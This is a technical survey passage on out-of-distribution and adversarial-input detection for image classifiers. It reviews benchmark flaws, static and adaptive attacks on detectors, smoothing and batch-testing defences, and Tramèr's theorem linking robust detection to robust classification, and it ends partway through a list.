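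The 5% error is also specific to one network. In the comparison by Rozumnyi and colleagues, NECO reached an AUROC of 0.962 on ImageNet-OOD using EVA02-L, an error of 3.8%, without training on OOD images. However, the images in ImageNet-OOD come from ImageNet-21k, which EVA02-L had also trained on, so the objects may not have been new to it.

The oracle experiments show that accuracy on the known classes does not guarantee that out-of-distribution inputs will be detected, as in the dog example. How often such overlaps occur in practice depends on the network and its inputs.

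### Replies in defence of post-hoc detectors

Post-hoc detectors work on an already trained classifier. *One Model, Many Behaviors* (2026) favours them because they need no OOD samples, leave the classifier's accuracy unchanged and avoid expensive retraining. These advantages hold even if detection is imperfect, and an operator may be unable to retrain a large model.

Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier's work on choosing a detector from the geometry of a classifier's features suggests that detectors fail in predictable ways. Across the training methods they studied, feature geometry correlated with detector rankings at 0.37 to 0.70.

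PCA can also help when fitted on normal data alone. Keeping only the main directions of the training features improved many detectors on convolutional networks, while on fine-tuned transformers it worked better to use separate directions for each predicted class. PCA removes some unhelpful variation, but the directions in which normal images vary most are not necessarily those that reveal an anomaly. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* tested two detectors, Relative Mahalanobis and ViM, that use the covariance of normal features to reduce irrelevant variation. Both helped on ResNets, but on the other networks they gave little or no improvement over Mahalanobis distance on ImageNet-OOD.

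Neither reply helps when an unfamiliar object has the same features as a known one, but they make a reasonable case for using post-hoc detectors where the features are informative and some misses are acceptable.

### Recognising the dataset instead of novelty

A detector tuned on OOD examples can seem much better than it is. Researchers usually tune on some images from an OOD dataset and test on others from the same dataset. The detector can't memorise the test images this way, but it can still learn what is distinctive about that dataset.

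Lee and Kang measured the effect by splitting each OOD dataset in half. In the usual protocol, they fitted a score on one half and tested it on the other half. In the hold-out protocol, they tested on the same images but fitted the score on the remaining OOD datasets. The table gives the average AUROC over 11 ImageNet classifiers and six CIFAR-100 architectures.

| Score | ImageNet, usual | ImageNet, held out | CIFAR-100, usual | CIFAR-100, held out |
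|---|---|---|---|---|
| VarRatio, nothing fitted | 0.891 | 0.891 | 0.808 | 0.808 |
| Linear, 13 summary measures | 0.921 | 0.902 | 0.852 | 0.804 |
| Linear, all features | 0.989 | 0.917 | 0.945 | 0.747 |
| Neural network, all features | 0.991 | 0.914 | 0.942 | 0.745 |

On ImageNet, fitting a linear score on all the features appears to raise AUROC by almost 10 points over VarRatio, which needs no fitting, but the gain is only about 2.5 points on an unfamiliar dataset. On CIFAR-100, the linear score ends up 6 points below VarRatio. With the threshold set to give 5% false alarms on ImageNet, the linear score appears to miss 4.98% of OOD images but misses 35.32% when the dataset is unfamiliar. On CIFAR-100, the figures are 26.20% and 79.84%.

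The main cause was that the fitted score could depend on which known class an image resembled. A detector tuned on iNaturalist might learn to flag images that lie near "daisy", which would catch more plants but would not help it catch textures. To test this, Lee and Kang fitted a linear score on an image's distances to all the classes, then sorted the distances by size and fitted it again. Sorting keeps the same distances but removes the information about which class each one belongs to. Sorting reduced the gap between the two protocols from 8.3 to 3.1 points on ImageNet and from 16.8 to 6.8 on CIFAR-100, and the gap shrank on all 17 networks.

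They also derived a formula for the gap. Let Δ be the average shift from the normal features to those of the target dataset, measured relative to the normal spread. Let θ be the angle between this shift and the average shift of the other datasets. For a linear score, the separation lost by fitting on the other datasets is

‖Δ‖(1 − cos θ).

If all OOD datasets shifted the features in the same direction, cos θ would be 1 and nothing would be lost. The average cos θ was 0.910 for measures that hid class identity, so a shift of length 2 would lose about 0.18 standard deviations. For measures that revealed class identity, the average was 0.418, and the same shift would lose about 1.16 standard deviations.

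This does not rule out all tuning. When Lee and Kang chose a single constant on OpenOOD's validation dataset, the gap was at most 0.02 points on either benchmark. But the oracle has the full advantage of the usual protocol, because its training and test images come from the same OOD dataset. Its high scores show that those datasets can be distinguished from in-distribution data, which is easier than recognising OOD inputs of a kind it has not seen.

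*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* reports a small experiment that fits this explanation. A network was trained on keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of a third, "OOD" class. It assigned bottles and cans to the third class but could not reliably do so for hamsters and mice, which are more like porcupines.

### Holding out one class as the anomaly

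In another common test, researchers fit the detector on all but one class of a single dataset and treat the remaining class as the anomaly. This avoids differences in style between datasets, but the held-out class may lie in the middle of the normal data.

*Testing the Test* (Ascárate, Lebrat and colleagues, 2026) held out each class in turn from Fashion-MNIST (clothing images), CIFAR-10, and Imagenette (a small subset of ImageNet). The study scored images by nearest-neighbour distance and two other standard methods, using either raw pixels or the latent codes of an autoencoder trained on the normal images.

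They also measured leakage, the average share of an image's nearest neighbours that belong to a different class. In a dataset with ten equally common classes, neighbours chosen at random would give a leakage of about 0.9. The inversion rate in the table is the share of tests with an AUROC below 0.5, meaning the detector tended to score the held-out class as more normal than the normal images.

| Dataset | Representation | Leakage | Inversion rate | Direction instability |
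|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST | Pixels | 0.24 | 3% | 0.10 |
| Fashion-MNIST | Latent codes | 0.23 | 23% | 0.30 |
| CIFAR-10 | Pixels | 0.76 | 43% | 0.50 |
| CIFAR-10 | Latent codes | 0.79 | 50% | 0.50 |
| Imagenette | Pixels | 0.78 | 43% | 0.63 |
| Imagenette | Latent codes | 0.84 | 50% | 0.63 |

Reversing the score would raise the AUROC for some held-out classes and lower it for others. Ascárate and colleagues measure this inconsistency with direction instability. They count the classes with an AUROC above 0.55 and those below 0.45, then subtract the larger group's share of all classes from 1. A value of 0 means that one direction works for every class. The value can exceed 0.5 because classes between the two thresholds count towards neither group.

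Ascárate and colleagues conclude that these tests provide little evidence about anomaly detection in general when leakage is high. That seems right for an average over classes, which can hide opposite results. But an operator may encounter an unfamiliar class that resembles the normal data, and a failure on that class would still matter. The experiments also do not cover classifier features, which usually separate the known classes much better than pixels do. Leakage does not fully explain the inversions either, since Fashion-MNIST had more of them with latent codes than with pixels at almost the same leakage.

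### Ink on skin photographs

Both kinds of test treat an image as a whole, but an anomaly may occupy only a small part of it. *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection* (Anthony, Liang and colleagues, 2026) studied objects and marks such as pen ink in medical and industrial images. The title refers to an experiment in which people counting basketball passes failed to notice someone in a gorilla suit.

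They labelled such artefacts by colour in 11,355 images from three public datasets. For the skin images, they trained classifiers to separate malignant from benign lesions only on photographs without ink, rulers or colour charts. They then tested 40 detectors on photographs with ink or colour charts.

Most detectors did better when the artefact's colour resembled that of the lesion. The AUROC of Mahalanobis distance was 31.5% higher for red ink than for black ink. When the colours were dissimilar, the average AUROC was 7.1 points lower for detectors based on hidden-layer features and 1.5 points lower for those based mainly on the classifier's last layers. The pattern remained when the researchers digitally recoloured the charts, so differences between the photographs do not fully explain it.

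In a further experiment, Anthony and colleagues trained classifiers to recognise enlarged hearts in chest X-rays, where the heart appears bright, and added small squares to the test images. Mahalanobis distance detected bright squares better than dark ones. When they darkened the hearts and retrained the classifiers, it detected dark squares better. This is good evidence that the classifier's task affects which artefacts can be detected from its features.

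The researchers' explanation is that colour differences lay mostly along directions in which normal features already varied a lot, and Mahalanobis distance discounts those directions. Removing the five directions most sensitive to colour narrowed the gap for several detectors. The researchers found these directions using labelled colour charts. The method carried over to ink, a different artefact, but it still needed examples of anomalies. Randomly changing colours during training gave mixed results, and the stronger version lowered the classifier's accuracy by 5.5 points.

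Here, an artefact that resembled the most important part of the image was easier to detect. This complicates the distinction between near and far OOD inputs, because researchers usually assume that an anomaly is harder to detect the more it resembles the training data.

### Should a detector flag covariate shift?

Ink on a photograph of a lesion does not change whether the lesion is malignant, so it is a form of covariate shift. OpenOOD's full-spectrum tests count images with covariate shift as normal and penalise a detector for flagging them. All the detectors evaluated did badly on these tests.

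*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* points out that detecting covariate shift can conflict with good classification. Designers build and train networks to ignore changes such as noise, and the better a network does this, the less its outputs can help detect those changes. Some training for detection also directly reduces accuracy. In the paper's tests on CIFAR-10, Outlier Exposure lowered accuracy on images with covariate shift by over 10%.

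Flagging an image that the classifier still labels correctly discards a useful answer or sends the image to a person unnecessarily. In the study by Anthony and colleagues, however, accuracy fell by about 20 percentage points on photographs with purple ink and 9 points on those with black ink. The colours that reduced accuracy most were not reliably the ones that Mahalanobis distance detected best.

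Guérin and colleagues brightened CIFAR-10 images in steps, which changed the tradeoff between stopping wrong answers and discarding correct ones. At the first step, the classifier was 80.4% accurate, so flagging 100 images would stop about 20 wrong answers and discard about 80 correct ones. At the last step, it was 37.9% accurate, so flagging 100 images would stop about 62 wrong answers and discard about 38 correct ones.

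An operator who installs a new camera does not know which of these situations applies until someone labels some of its photographs. For a mild shift, it may therefore be better to respond to a rise in flagged images by remeasuring the classifier's accuracy than by rejecting every image.

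## How well do detectors catch adversarial inputs?

When attackers don't try to evade detection, detectors catch some adversarial inputs very reliably and others barely at all. Attackers who know about the detector have beaten almost every one that researchers have tested against them, usually with changes too small for people to notice.

### How a small change alters the answer

An attacker who wants the classifier to label a cat "dog" has to lower z_cat − z_dog, the gap between the two raw scores. For small changes a network behaves almost like a linear function, so changing the pixel values by δ₁, δ₂, … changes the gap by about

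g₁δ₁ + g₂δ₂ + …,

where gᵢ, the gradient, measures how strongly the gap responds to pixel value i. If no value may change by more than ε, the largest possible drop is ε(|g₁| + |g₂| + …). The attacker gets it by moving every value by ε in whichever direction lowers the gap.

Suppose an image has 3,072 values on a scale from 0 to 1, and an attacker can change each by up to ε = 8/255. If the gap between the classifier's "cat" and "dog" logits has a gradient of size 0.05 for every value, changing one value can lower the gap by 0.0016, and changing all of them can lower it by 4.8. A classifier that favoured "cat" by 3, or 95% probability, would then give "dog" 86%. Random changes of the same size would typically shift the gap by about 0.09, because most of them cancel out.

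Most anomaly scores, like the classifier's outputs, are smooth functions of the pixels. An attacker who can compute the gradient of the score can use it to lower the score, just as they would use the classifier's gradient to change its prediction.

### Three kinds of test

Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, test each detector against attackers with three levels of knowledge. In a static attack, the attacker does not know that a detector exists and tries to fool only the classifier. In an adaptive attack, the attacker knows everything about the detector, including its parameters, and tries to fool both it and the classifier. An attacker with partial knowledge knows the type of detector and how its designers trained it, but has neither the trained detector nor its exact training data. This attacker can train a substitute detector on similar data, alter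 images to fool it, and hope that they also fool the real detector.

A detector that fails the static test needs no further testing, since better-informed attackers could fool it with the same images. Passing is only weak evidence that a detector would pass the other two tests.

### Results against static attacks

Some unsupervised detectors catch adversarial inputs very well. In *A New Kind of Adversarial Example*, Borji (2026) ran a Mahalanobis detector on CIFAR-10 at a 5% false-alarm rate. It flagged 98% of images altered with PGD but only 70% of house-number images. A detector based on the highest softmax probability flagged none of the PGD images.

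Lorenz, Fernandez and colleagues (2024) tested 16 detectors against four static attacks in *Deciphering the Definition of Adversarial Robustness for Post-Hoc OOD Detectors*. The table gives AUROC for five of the detectors against two of the attacks. The PGD attack changed pixel values by at most 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and 4/255 on ImageNet. Relative Mahalanobis is an input's distance from the nearest class mean minus its distance from the overall mean of the normal data. The energy score combines the classifier's raw scores for all the classes into one number.

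| Detector | CIFAR-10, PGD | CIFAR-10, DeepFool | ImageNet, PGD | ImageNet, DeepFool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis | 0.845 | 0.796 | 0.9995 | 0.492 |
| Relative Mahalanobis | 0.827 | 0.858 | 0.952 | 0.651 |
| Nearest neighbours | 0.692 | 0.858 | 0.557 | 0.581 |
| Highest softmax probability | 0.436 | 0.869 | 0.041 | 0.608 |
| Energy | 0.396 | 0.847 | 0.001 | 0.638 |

On ImageNet, Mahalanobis distance separates PGD images from clean ones almost perfectly but does no better than guessing on DeepFool images. None of the 16 detectors scored above 0.66 on DeepFool. DeepFool stops once the label changes, so the image ends up just past the boundary between two classes. PGD keeps increasing the classifier's error until it runs out of steps, which can move the image's features much farther from those of normal images.

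This also explains the energy score's AUROC of 0.001. PGD often gives the wrong class a higher raw score than classes receive on ordinary photographs, so the detector ranks nearly every attacked image as more normal than nearly every clean one. The detector could catch most of these images by also flagging anomaly scores below a low cutoff, set so that 2.5% of clean images fall under it. The unrounded AUROC is 0.0012, so at most 0.0012/0.025, or about 5%, of the attacked images can score above that cutoff. The added check would catch the remaining 95% or so of PGD images but do little against DeepFool.

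Detectors did worse in a study that used a larger set of attacks. *TriScore* (Gursoy and Mansard, 2026) compared 16 detectors on four ImageNet classifiers, using ten static attacks. The average AUROC ranged from 0.47 to 0.72 depending on the detector and classifier. The paper's own detector, also called TriScore, had the highest average on all four classifiers, but at a 5% false-alarm rate it flagged only 6.4% to 13.2% of the attacked images. The comparison did not include Mahalanobis distance, which did best against PGD in the study by Lorenz and colleagues.

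### How researchers design an adaptive evaluation

An adaptive evaluation puts the detector's score into the attack's objective. In one common form, the attacker looks for an image x′ near the original x that maximises

classifier's error on x′ − λ · anomaly score of x′.

The weight λ sets how strongly the attack optimizes for evading the detector. The attack succeeds on an image only if the classifier mislabels it and the detector's score stays below the threshold, so a good evaluation reports how often both happen.

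The evaluator can easily make this attack too weak by accident, so a failed attack may reflect a poor objective rather than a strong detector. If λ is too small, the detector catches the images. If it is too large, the search makes the images look normal but never changes the label. A score that jumps, or that varies by orders of magnitude, gives the search no useful direction, so the evaluator has to replace it with a smoother quantity that is low when the detector accepts the image.

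Carlini and Wagner attacked a detector that uses dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network. The detector runs the same image through 30 random versions of the classifier and flags it if their answers vary too much. The first adaptive attack tried to reduce this variation directly, but the detector still caught 60% of the images. The second tried to make many random versions of the network agree on the wrong label, which would also keep the variation small. It succeeded 98% of the time.

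### Ten detectors in 2017

Carlini and Wagner examined ten detectors from seven papers, including the dropout detector. Four learned from adversarial examples. The other six did not need any, although two of them change the classifier's input instead of computing an anomaly score. The attacks below all search for the smallest change that succeeds, and "larger" means larger than the change needed when there is no detector.

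| Detector | Learns from adversarial examples | Static attack | Adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra "adversarial" class in the classifier | Yes | Catches 98.5% on MNIST | Always succeeds, change 10% larger |
| Separate network on images | Yes | Catches 98% on MNIST | Always succeeds, change 13% larger |
| Separate network on inner layers | Yes | Catches 81% on CIFAR-10 with 28% false alarms | Succeeds, change 34% larger |
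| PCA of inner layers | Yes | Catches 62% on MNIST with 37% false alarms | Not needed |
| PCA of pixels | No | Works on MNIST, fails on CIFAR-10 | Succeeds |
| Classifier limited to main PCA directions | No | Not tested | Succeeds more easily than on an ordinary convolutional network |
| Comparison of whole sets of images | No | Catches nothing | Not needed |
| Density of last hidden layer | No | Works on MNIST, fails on CIFAR-10 | Succeeds on MNIST, change 86% larger |
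| Dropout | No | Catches 75% on MNIST and 95% on CIFAR-10 | Succeeds 98% of the time, change 80% larger on MNIST and about five times as large on CIFAR-10 |
| Blurring the image | No | Undoes 80% of weak attacks | Succeeds, change no larger |

The PCA detector was based on Hendrycks and Gimpel's observation that adversarial images put more weight than natural ones on the last principal components, the directions in which normal images vary least. Carlini and Wagner confirmed this on MNIST but traced it to a quirk of the dataset. MNIST digits sit in the middle of the picture, so the border pixels are almost always exactly zero, and the last 74 components consist mainly of those pixels. Attacks that ignore the detector make the border slightly grey, which puts more weight on these components. An attacker can evade the detector by leaving them unchanged. On CIFAR-10, where photographs fill the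 whole frame, Carlini and Wagner found no difference between clean and attacked images.

The density detector applies kernel density estimation to each class's features at the last hidden layer, and flags an input whose density is low for its assigned class. It caught attacks on MNIST that were not designed to evade it. On CIFAR-10, the altered image had a higher density than the original photograph 80% of the time. In those cases, if the same threshold applies to both images, any threshold that flags the altered image also flags the original, so density is generally a poor way to tell them apart. To evade the detector on MNIST as well, the attack added a penalty that fell to zero once the altered digit had a higher density than half of the training digits. The resulting changes were large enough to start becoming visible.

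Carlini and Wagner say the dropout detector was the only one of the ten that they did not break completely, because evading it was almost as hard for an attacker who knew everything as for one who did not know the network's parameters. Even so, the CIFAR-10 photographs altered to evade it looked unchanged to people.

"Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected" (Carlini and Wagner, 2017), a study of ten detectors, recommends testing detectors with strong attacks that take many steps, since most of the ten could catch simple ones. It also recommends building an adaptive attack and showing that it fails, reporting the detection rate at a 1% false-alarm rate, using harder datasets than MNIST, and releasing code. Seven of the ten detectors had no public code, even after requests to their authors.

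### Later re-evaluations

Many researchers began to test their defences with adaptive attacks, but these attacks were often weak. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues broke thirteen published defences, including some detectors. Most of the defences' designers had tried to evaluate them adaptively. Tramèr and colleagues usually used simpler attacks than the designers had, but tailored each one to the defence.

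An attack on a classifier protected by a detector has to fool both. Bryniarski, Hingun and colleagues (2021) found that attacks often pursue one of these goals at the expense of the other, so they adjusted each step of their attack to make progress on one without undoing the other. Against four recent detectors, this reduced the classifier's accuracy to 0%, and the detectors caught none of the altered images.

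### Adaptive attacks on TriScore

One might expect TriScore to resist an adaptive attack because it combines three signals. The first is an energy score, the second is the smallest change to the classifier's features that would change its top class, and the third is whether its probabilities stay the same when the image is flipped or slightly cropped. The detector standardises the signals on normal data and gives the most weight to whichever is most unusual for the input, so an attacker has to keep all three within their normal range.

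Gursoy and Mansard attacked the detector with full knowledge of how it worked, using 2,000 images per classifier and changing each pixel value by at most 4/255. For each weight λ that the attack placed on evading the detector, the table shows the percentage of images that were both misclassified and undetected at a 5% false-alarm rate.

| Classifier | λ = 0 (static) | λ = 0.25 | λ = 0.5 | λ = 1 | λ = 2 | λ = 4 |
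|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 77.0 | 96.0 | 95.3 | 70.7 | 26.2 | 24.2 |
| RegNet | 44.7 | 97.2 | 97.1 | 87.4 | 17.6 | 14.8 |
| ViT-B/16 | 33.2 | 82.4 | 86.5 | 80.6 | 24.7 | 20.2 |
| Swin-T | 16.3 | 98.9 | 99.3 | 97.4 | 31.0 | 21.6 |

With the best weight λ for each classifier, the attack succeeded on 86% to 99% of images. Combining three signals did not stop it, because a single search can lower all three. An evaluator who had tried only λ = 2 would have reported success rates below a third and might have called the detector robust.

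The λ = 0 column also shows how much static results depend on the attack. On Swin-T, this static attack left only 16.3% of images misclassified and undetected, but TriScore had flagged just 6.8% of the images from the ten static attacks. Gursoy and Mansard claim robustness only against static attacks and say that TriScore does not withstand an attacker who knows about it.

### Distorted images that keep their correct label

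Borji studied a different kind of altered image, which an attacker distorts heavily while keeping the classifier's answer correct. At the largest distortions the images look like coloured noise, and the five people in a pilot study recognised only about 8% of them. The classifier still gave the original label with nearly 100% confidence. These images are not adversarial in the usual sense, because the classifier makes no error, but they are useful for testing a detector, since a system should not assign high confidence to images that people can rarely recognise.

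At a 5% false-alarm rate on CIFAR-10, detectors based on softmax probability and energy flagged none of these images, while Mahalanobis distance flagged all of them. Borji then added the Mahalanobis distance to the attack's objective with a weight of only 0.001, and that detector's detection rate fell from 100% to 0%. The new images were as distorted as before, and the classifier still labelled all of them correctly. They were far from any photograph in pixel space, but their features were close to those of an ordinary class member.

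The original 100% detection rate was also specific to the network. On a small vision transformer, Mahalanobis distance caught only 43% to 50% of the distorted images, even when the attack wasn't designed to evade it. On the CIFAR-10 network, a nearest-neighbour detector that compared the direction of feature vectors caught none of the distorted images.

### Making normal inputs look anomalous

An attacker can also raise the anomaly score of a normal input, so that the system rejects, for example, a photograph of a cat that the classifier would have labelled correctly. Someone might do this to shut out particular users, or to produce so many false alarms that operators stop paying attention.

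In *Your Out-of-Distribution Detection Method is Not Robust!*, Azizmalayeri, Soltani Moakhar and colleagues (2022) attacked the detector itself in both directions. They used PGD, changing pixel values by at most 8/255, and averaged the results over eight OOD datasets. The table gives the AUROC with CIFAR-10 as the normal data.

| Detector | No attack | Normal inputs attacked | OOD inputs attacked | Both attacked |
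|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vision transformer, Mahalanobis | 0.995 | 0.136 | 0.495 | 0.000 |
| Vision transformer, softmax probability | 0.975 | 0.448 | 0.172 | 0.002 |
| Adversarially trained classifier, OpenMax | 0.821 | 0.613 | 0.648 | 0.415 |
| ATD | 0.943 | 0.837 | 0.862 | 0.693 |

When the attack altered only the normal images, the detector that was nearly perfect without an attack had an AUROC of 0.136, so it usually ranked a slightly altered CIFAR-10 image as more anomalous than an unaltered image from another dataset. Raising the scores of normal images hurt this detector more than lowering the scores of OOD images, while the opposite was true for softmax probability. When the attack altered both sets, every detector almost always ranked normal images as more anomalous than OOD images. This is a harsh test, because few attackers control all the inputs a system receives.

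Adversarial training, which trains the classifier on images altered by an attack, made detection more robust but less accurate on unaltered images. ATD, the researchers' own method, kept more of both the robustness and the accuracy. It trains a separate network to distinguish the features of normal images from those of other images, and it applies attacks to the examples during training. It is not an unsupervised detector, because it also trains on photographs of food as examples of outliers.

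The same study shows how misleading a static test can be for a detector designed to be robust. OSAD had an AUROC of 0.813 for OOD detection under an attack on the classifier, the kind of attack its designers had used to evaluate it. An attack on the detection score reduced the AUROC to 0.544.

### Smoothing the score with noise

If a detector's score changes sharply under tiny alterations, averaging it over random noise might make it harder to manipulate. Stoica, Hekal and Lomuscio (2026), in *A Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection Framework via Synergistic Smoothing*, present a detector called ROSS that builds on this idea. It makes 25 noisy copies of the input and computes an existing score for each, with higher values meaning more normal. It then takes the median m of the 25 scores and their typical deviation d from the median. Inputs whose median is below a threshold t, which 5% of normal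 inputs fall under, keep the median as their score. The rest get

t + (m − t)(1 + 0.05/d),

so stable scores earn a bonus. An input with m − t = 1 ends up 2 above the threshold if d is 0.05 but only 1.1 above it if d is 0.5. ROSS withholds the bonus below the threshold because some far OOD inputs have scores that are low but very stable.

Stoica and colleagues attacked normal inputs to make them look anomalous and OOD inputs to make them look normal. With changes of up to 8/255 on CIFAR-10, four ordinary scores had AUROCs between 0.03 and 0.36, and adding ROSS raised these to between 0.51 and 0.59. On CIFAR-100, it raised them from at most 0.18 to between 0.38 and 0.45. These improvements are large, but they only bring the detectors roughly to the level of guessing, which has an AUROC of 0.5. ROSS was more useful against smaller changes. At 2/255 on CIFAR-10, its best version had an AUROC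 of 0.81 against both kinds of attack.

The attack in these experiments followed the gradient of the underlying score, not of ROSS's final score. An attacker who knew about the noise could look for a change that works on most of the noisy copies. The successful attack on the dropout detector was similar: it looked for a change that worked on most random versions of the network. The AUROCs above are therefore better read as results against an attacker who knows the underlying score but not the smoothing.

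### Testing a batch of inputs

A detector can combine weak evidence from many inputs by testing whether a batch as a whole looks normal. In 2017, a test that compared sets of images failed on CIFAR-10 even with all 10,000 test images. Newer versions compare the classifier's features instead. Zhou, Tian and colleagues (2026) found in *USAD* that one such test caught 91% of batches of 100 adversarial images but only 59% of batches of 20.

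They attribute the drop to what the test measures, which is mainly a shift in the average of the features. Adversarial images may instead change how widely the features spread. USAD measures that spread as

V = average of k(f, f) − average of k(f, f′),

where f and f′ are the features of two images and k is their similarity. With the usual choice of k, an image's similarity to itself is 1, so V is 1 minus the average similarity between images. USAD compares V for the incoming batch with V for a reference set of clean images. It also adds random noise to the images and compares how the features respond, then combines the two results.

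To control false alarms, USAD mixes the batch with the reference images, splits them at random many times, and computes the same statistic for each split. It raises an alarm only if the original split gives a more extreme value than, say, 95% of the random ones. Zhou and colleagues report that with changes of up to 4/255, the test caught nearly every batch of just ten adversarial images. They also report that it remained effective against several unseen attacks and an adaptive attack, and on batches in which as few as 20% of the images were adversarial.

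If this robustness lasts, batch testing would be an exception to the pattern since 2017, but many earlier defences also withstood the first adaptive attack their designers tried. An alarm also applies to the whole batch, so it does not identify which images are adversarial, and an attacker who needs only one success can hide a single image among many normal ones. A harmless change, such as a new camera, can set off the alarm too, because the method tests for any difference from the reference set. At a false-alarm rate of 5% per batch, a system that receives a million normal images in batches of ten would raise about 5,000 false alarms.

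### Attackers who do not know the detector

Keeping the detector secret offers limited protection. Carlini and Wagner gave the attacker half of the MNIST training data and used the other half to train a classifier with an extra "adversarial" class. Images that fooled the attacker's own copy fooled the real classifier 98% of the time. Against the density detector, the attacker needed only 5% of the training data to build a substitute, and the attack worked as well as it did with full knowledge. Borji fitted a Mahalanobis detector on data that the attack had not used, and it also flagged none of the distorted images. In the density and Mahalanobis tests, the attacker had access to the classifier itself.

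The attacker may not have to guess the right type of detector. Gursoy and Mansard took the images they had made to evade TriScore and tested them on five other detectors, including ones based on softmax probability, energy and gradients. At a 5% false-alarm rate, at least 99% of the images got past each detector.

Detectors are most useful against attackers who run a published attack on the classifier without considering that a detector might also check the input. Mahalanobis distance, for example, catches 98% of PGD images on CIFAR-10. But operators cannot choose which attack they face, and the same method does no better than chance against DeepFool on ImageNet.

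Repeated attempts improve the operator's chances of catching an attacker, but only if the detector is already fairly good. Suppose flags are independent and the detector catches 13% of attacked images, as TriScore did on its best classifier, and wrongly flags 5% of ordinary ones. Someone who sends 20 attacked images then has a 94% chance of triggering at least one flag, but someone who sends 20 ordinary photographs has a 64% chance.

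## What can be guaranteed about detection?

No theorem guarantees that a detector fitted on normal data alone will catch every kind of anomaly, and in some settings researchers have proved that no such detector can exist. Conformal calibration controls the false alarm rate but not the detection rate. Guarantees about detecting anomalies require further assumptions or data, such as a batch of unlabelled test inputs to learn from or a limit on how far an attacker can change an image.

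### Turning a robust detector into a robust classifier

*Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (Tramèr, 2022) proves that anyone with a detector that withstands changes of size ε can build a classifier that withstands changes of size ε/2. This limits how much easier it can be to detect an altered image than to classify it, even though a detector only has to notice that something is wrong.

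The theorem treats the classifier and its detector as one system D, which either labels an input or rejects it. D is robust on a photograph x with correct label y if

D(x) = y, and D(x′) is y or "reject" whenever d(x, x′) ≤ ε.

Here d is any distance measure that obeys the triangle inequality. The condition D(x) = y excludes systems that reject everything. Robust accuracy is the share of photographs on which D is robust. To be robust, a classifier F that cannot reject must label every x′ in range as y.

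To build F from D, take a possibly altered input x̂ and follow two steps:

1. Run D on x̂. If D gives a label, return that label.
2. If D rejects x̂, search the inputs within ε/2 of x̂ for one that D accepts, and return its label. If there is none, guess.

Suppose an attacker moves a cat photograph x by at most ε/2 to reach x̂, and D is robust on x. If D accepts x̂, it must label it "cat", because x̂ is within ε of x. If D rejects x̂, the search will find something, because x itself is within ε/2 of x̂ and D accepts x. The search may find a different input x′, but the triangle inequality gives

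d(x, x′) ≤ d(x, x̂) + d(x̂, x′) ≤ ε/2 + ε/2 = ε.

D accepts x′ and is robust at this distance, so it must label x′ "cat". F is therefore correct, and its robust accuracy at ε/2 is at least as high as D's at ε. Similarly, an error-correcting code that can detect a certain number of errors can correct half as many.

Conversely, a classifier that is robust at ε/2 can be turned into a detector that is robust at ε. The detector rejects an input x̂ whenever some input within ε/2 of it gets a different label. Suppose an attacker alters a cat image by ε to produce x̂. The midpoint between the two images is within ε/2 of both, so the classifier labels it "cat", and the detector either labels x̂ "cat" or rejects it. The detector also rejects unaltered images on which the classifier is not robust, so its accuracy on unaltered images may be no higher than the classifier's robust accuracy.

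Neither construction is practical, because Step 2 searches a region with thousands of dimensions for an input that a neural network accepts, and no efficient method is guaranteed to find one. But the construction uses the trained detector unchanged, so it needs no extra training data.

### What published detectors implied

By Tramèr's theorem, a detector with 90% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 against changes of up to 8/255 could be turned into a very slow classifier with 90% robust accuracy at 4/255. The best classifier known in 2022 reached about 79% without extra training data.

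The RobustBench leaderboard ranks CIFAR-10 classifiers at 8/255, so it offers a direct comparison for detectors tested at 16/255. *Auto-ART* (2026) gives a robust accuracy of 70.69% for a 2023 classifier by Wang and colleagues, which it describes as state of the art, but *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) ranks that classifier fifth and one by Bartoldson and colleagues first. A detector with 90% robust accuracy at 16/255 would imply a classifier with 90% at 8/255, about 19 points better than Wang and colleagues'.

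Tramèr applied this check to 14 published detectors. Where a paper gave only separate error rates, he estimated robust accuracy by subtracting the false-alarm rate, the share of attacks missed and the classifier's ordinary error rate from 100%. JTLA, for example, had rates of 20%, 19% and 5% on CIFAR-10, which leaves 56%. The table shows five of the detectors. Perturbation sizes given as fractions limit the change to each pixel value, and the others limit the Euclidean distance between the original and altered images.

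| Detector | Data | Size of change | Claimed robust accuracy | Best classifier at half the size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis | CIFAR-10 | 20/255 | 81% | 59% |
| JTLA | CIFAR-10 | 4.0 | 56% | 10% |
| Odds | CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 66% | 79% |
| Feature Squeezing | ImageNet | 1.0 | 67% | 54% |
| PCA of pixels | ImageNet | 10/255 | 76% | 30% |

Twelve of the 14 implied a classifier more robust than any then known, most of them by a wide margin. Odds was one of the two exceptions. JTLA's results on MNIST were especially implausible. They covered changes of up to 8.9, more than the average distance from a digit to the nearest image of a different class, so an attacker could often replace the digit altogether.

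Most of the 14 papers tested only fixed attacks, and Tramèr treated their results as claims about the worst case. Adaptive attacks later broke many of these detectors. The theorem does not prove the claims false, since an inefficient classifier might be more robust than any efficient one. Tramèr doubts this because data seems to limit robustness more than computation does. Other researchers have proved that, for one artificial task, a more robust classifier needs more data however much computation it uses. On CIFAR-10, adversarial training already reaches 100% robust accuracy on the training images, so the difficulty is generalising to new ones. But computation is the obstacle in some artificial tasks, so the argument depends partly on a judgement about natural images.

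Certified defences, whose robustness is mathematically proven, fit the factor of two closely. A certified classifier reached 39% at a perturbation size of 4/255, and a certified detector reached 37% at 8/255. When those sizes were doubled, the classifier reached 33% and the detector 32%.

The theorem does not cover adversarial patches, such as a sticker placed on an object, because the usual measure of a patch's size does not obey the triangle inequality. It also does not apply to an airplane shown to a cat-and-dog classifier, because the airplane is not a slightly altered version of a normal input.

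### When the attacker has more computing power

Tramèr's theorem relates two kinds of defence without settling whether either is achievable. Gluch, Goldwasser and Struss (2025), in *Does More Compute Make Every Adversarial Attack Transferable?*, prove that every learnable classification task has at least one of two things. For a computing budget S, these are:

- an attack of size about S that works against every defender much smaller than √S, or
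- a defence of size about S that works against every attacker much smaller than √S.
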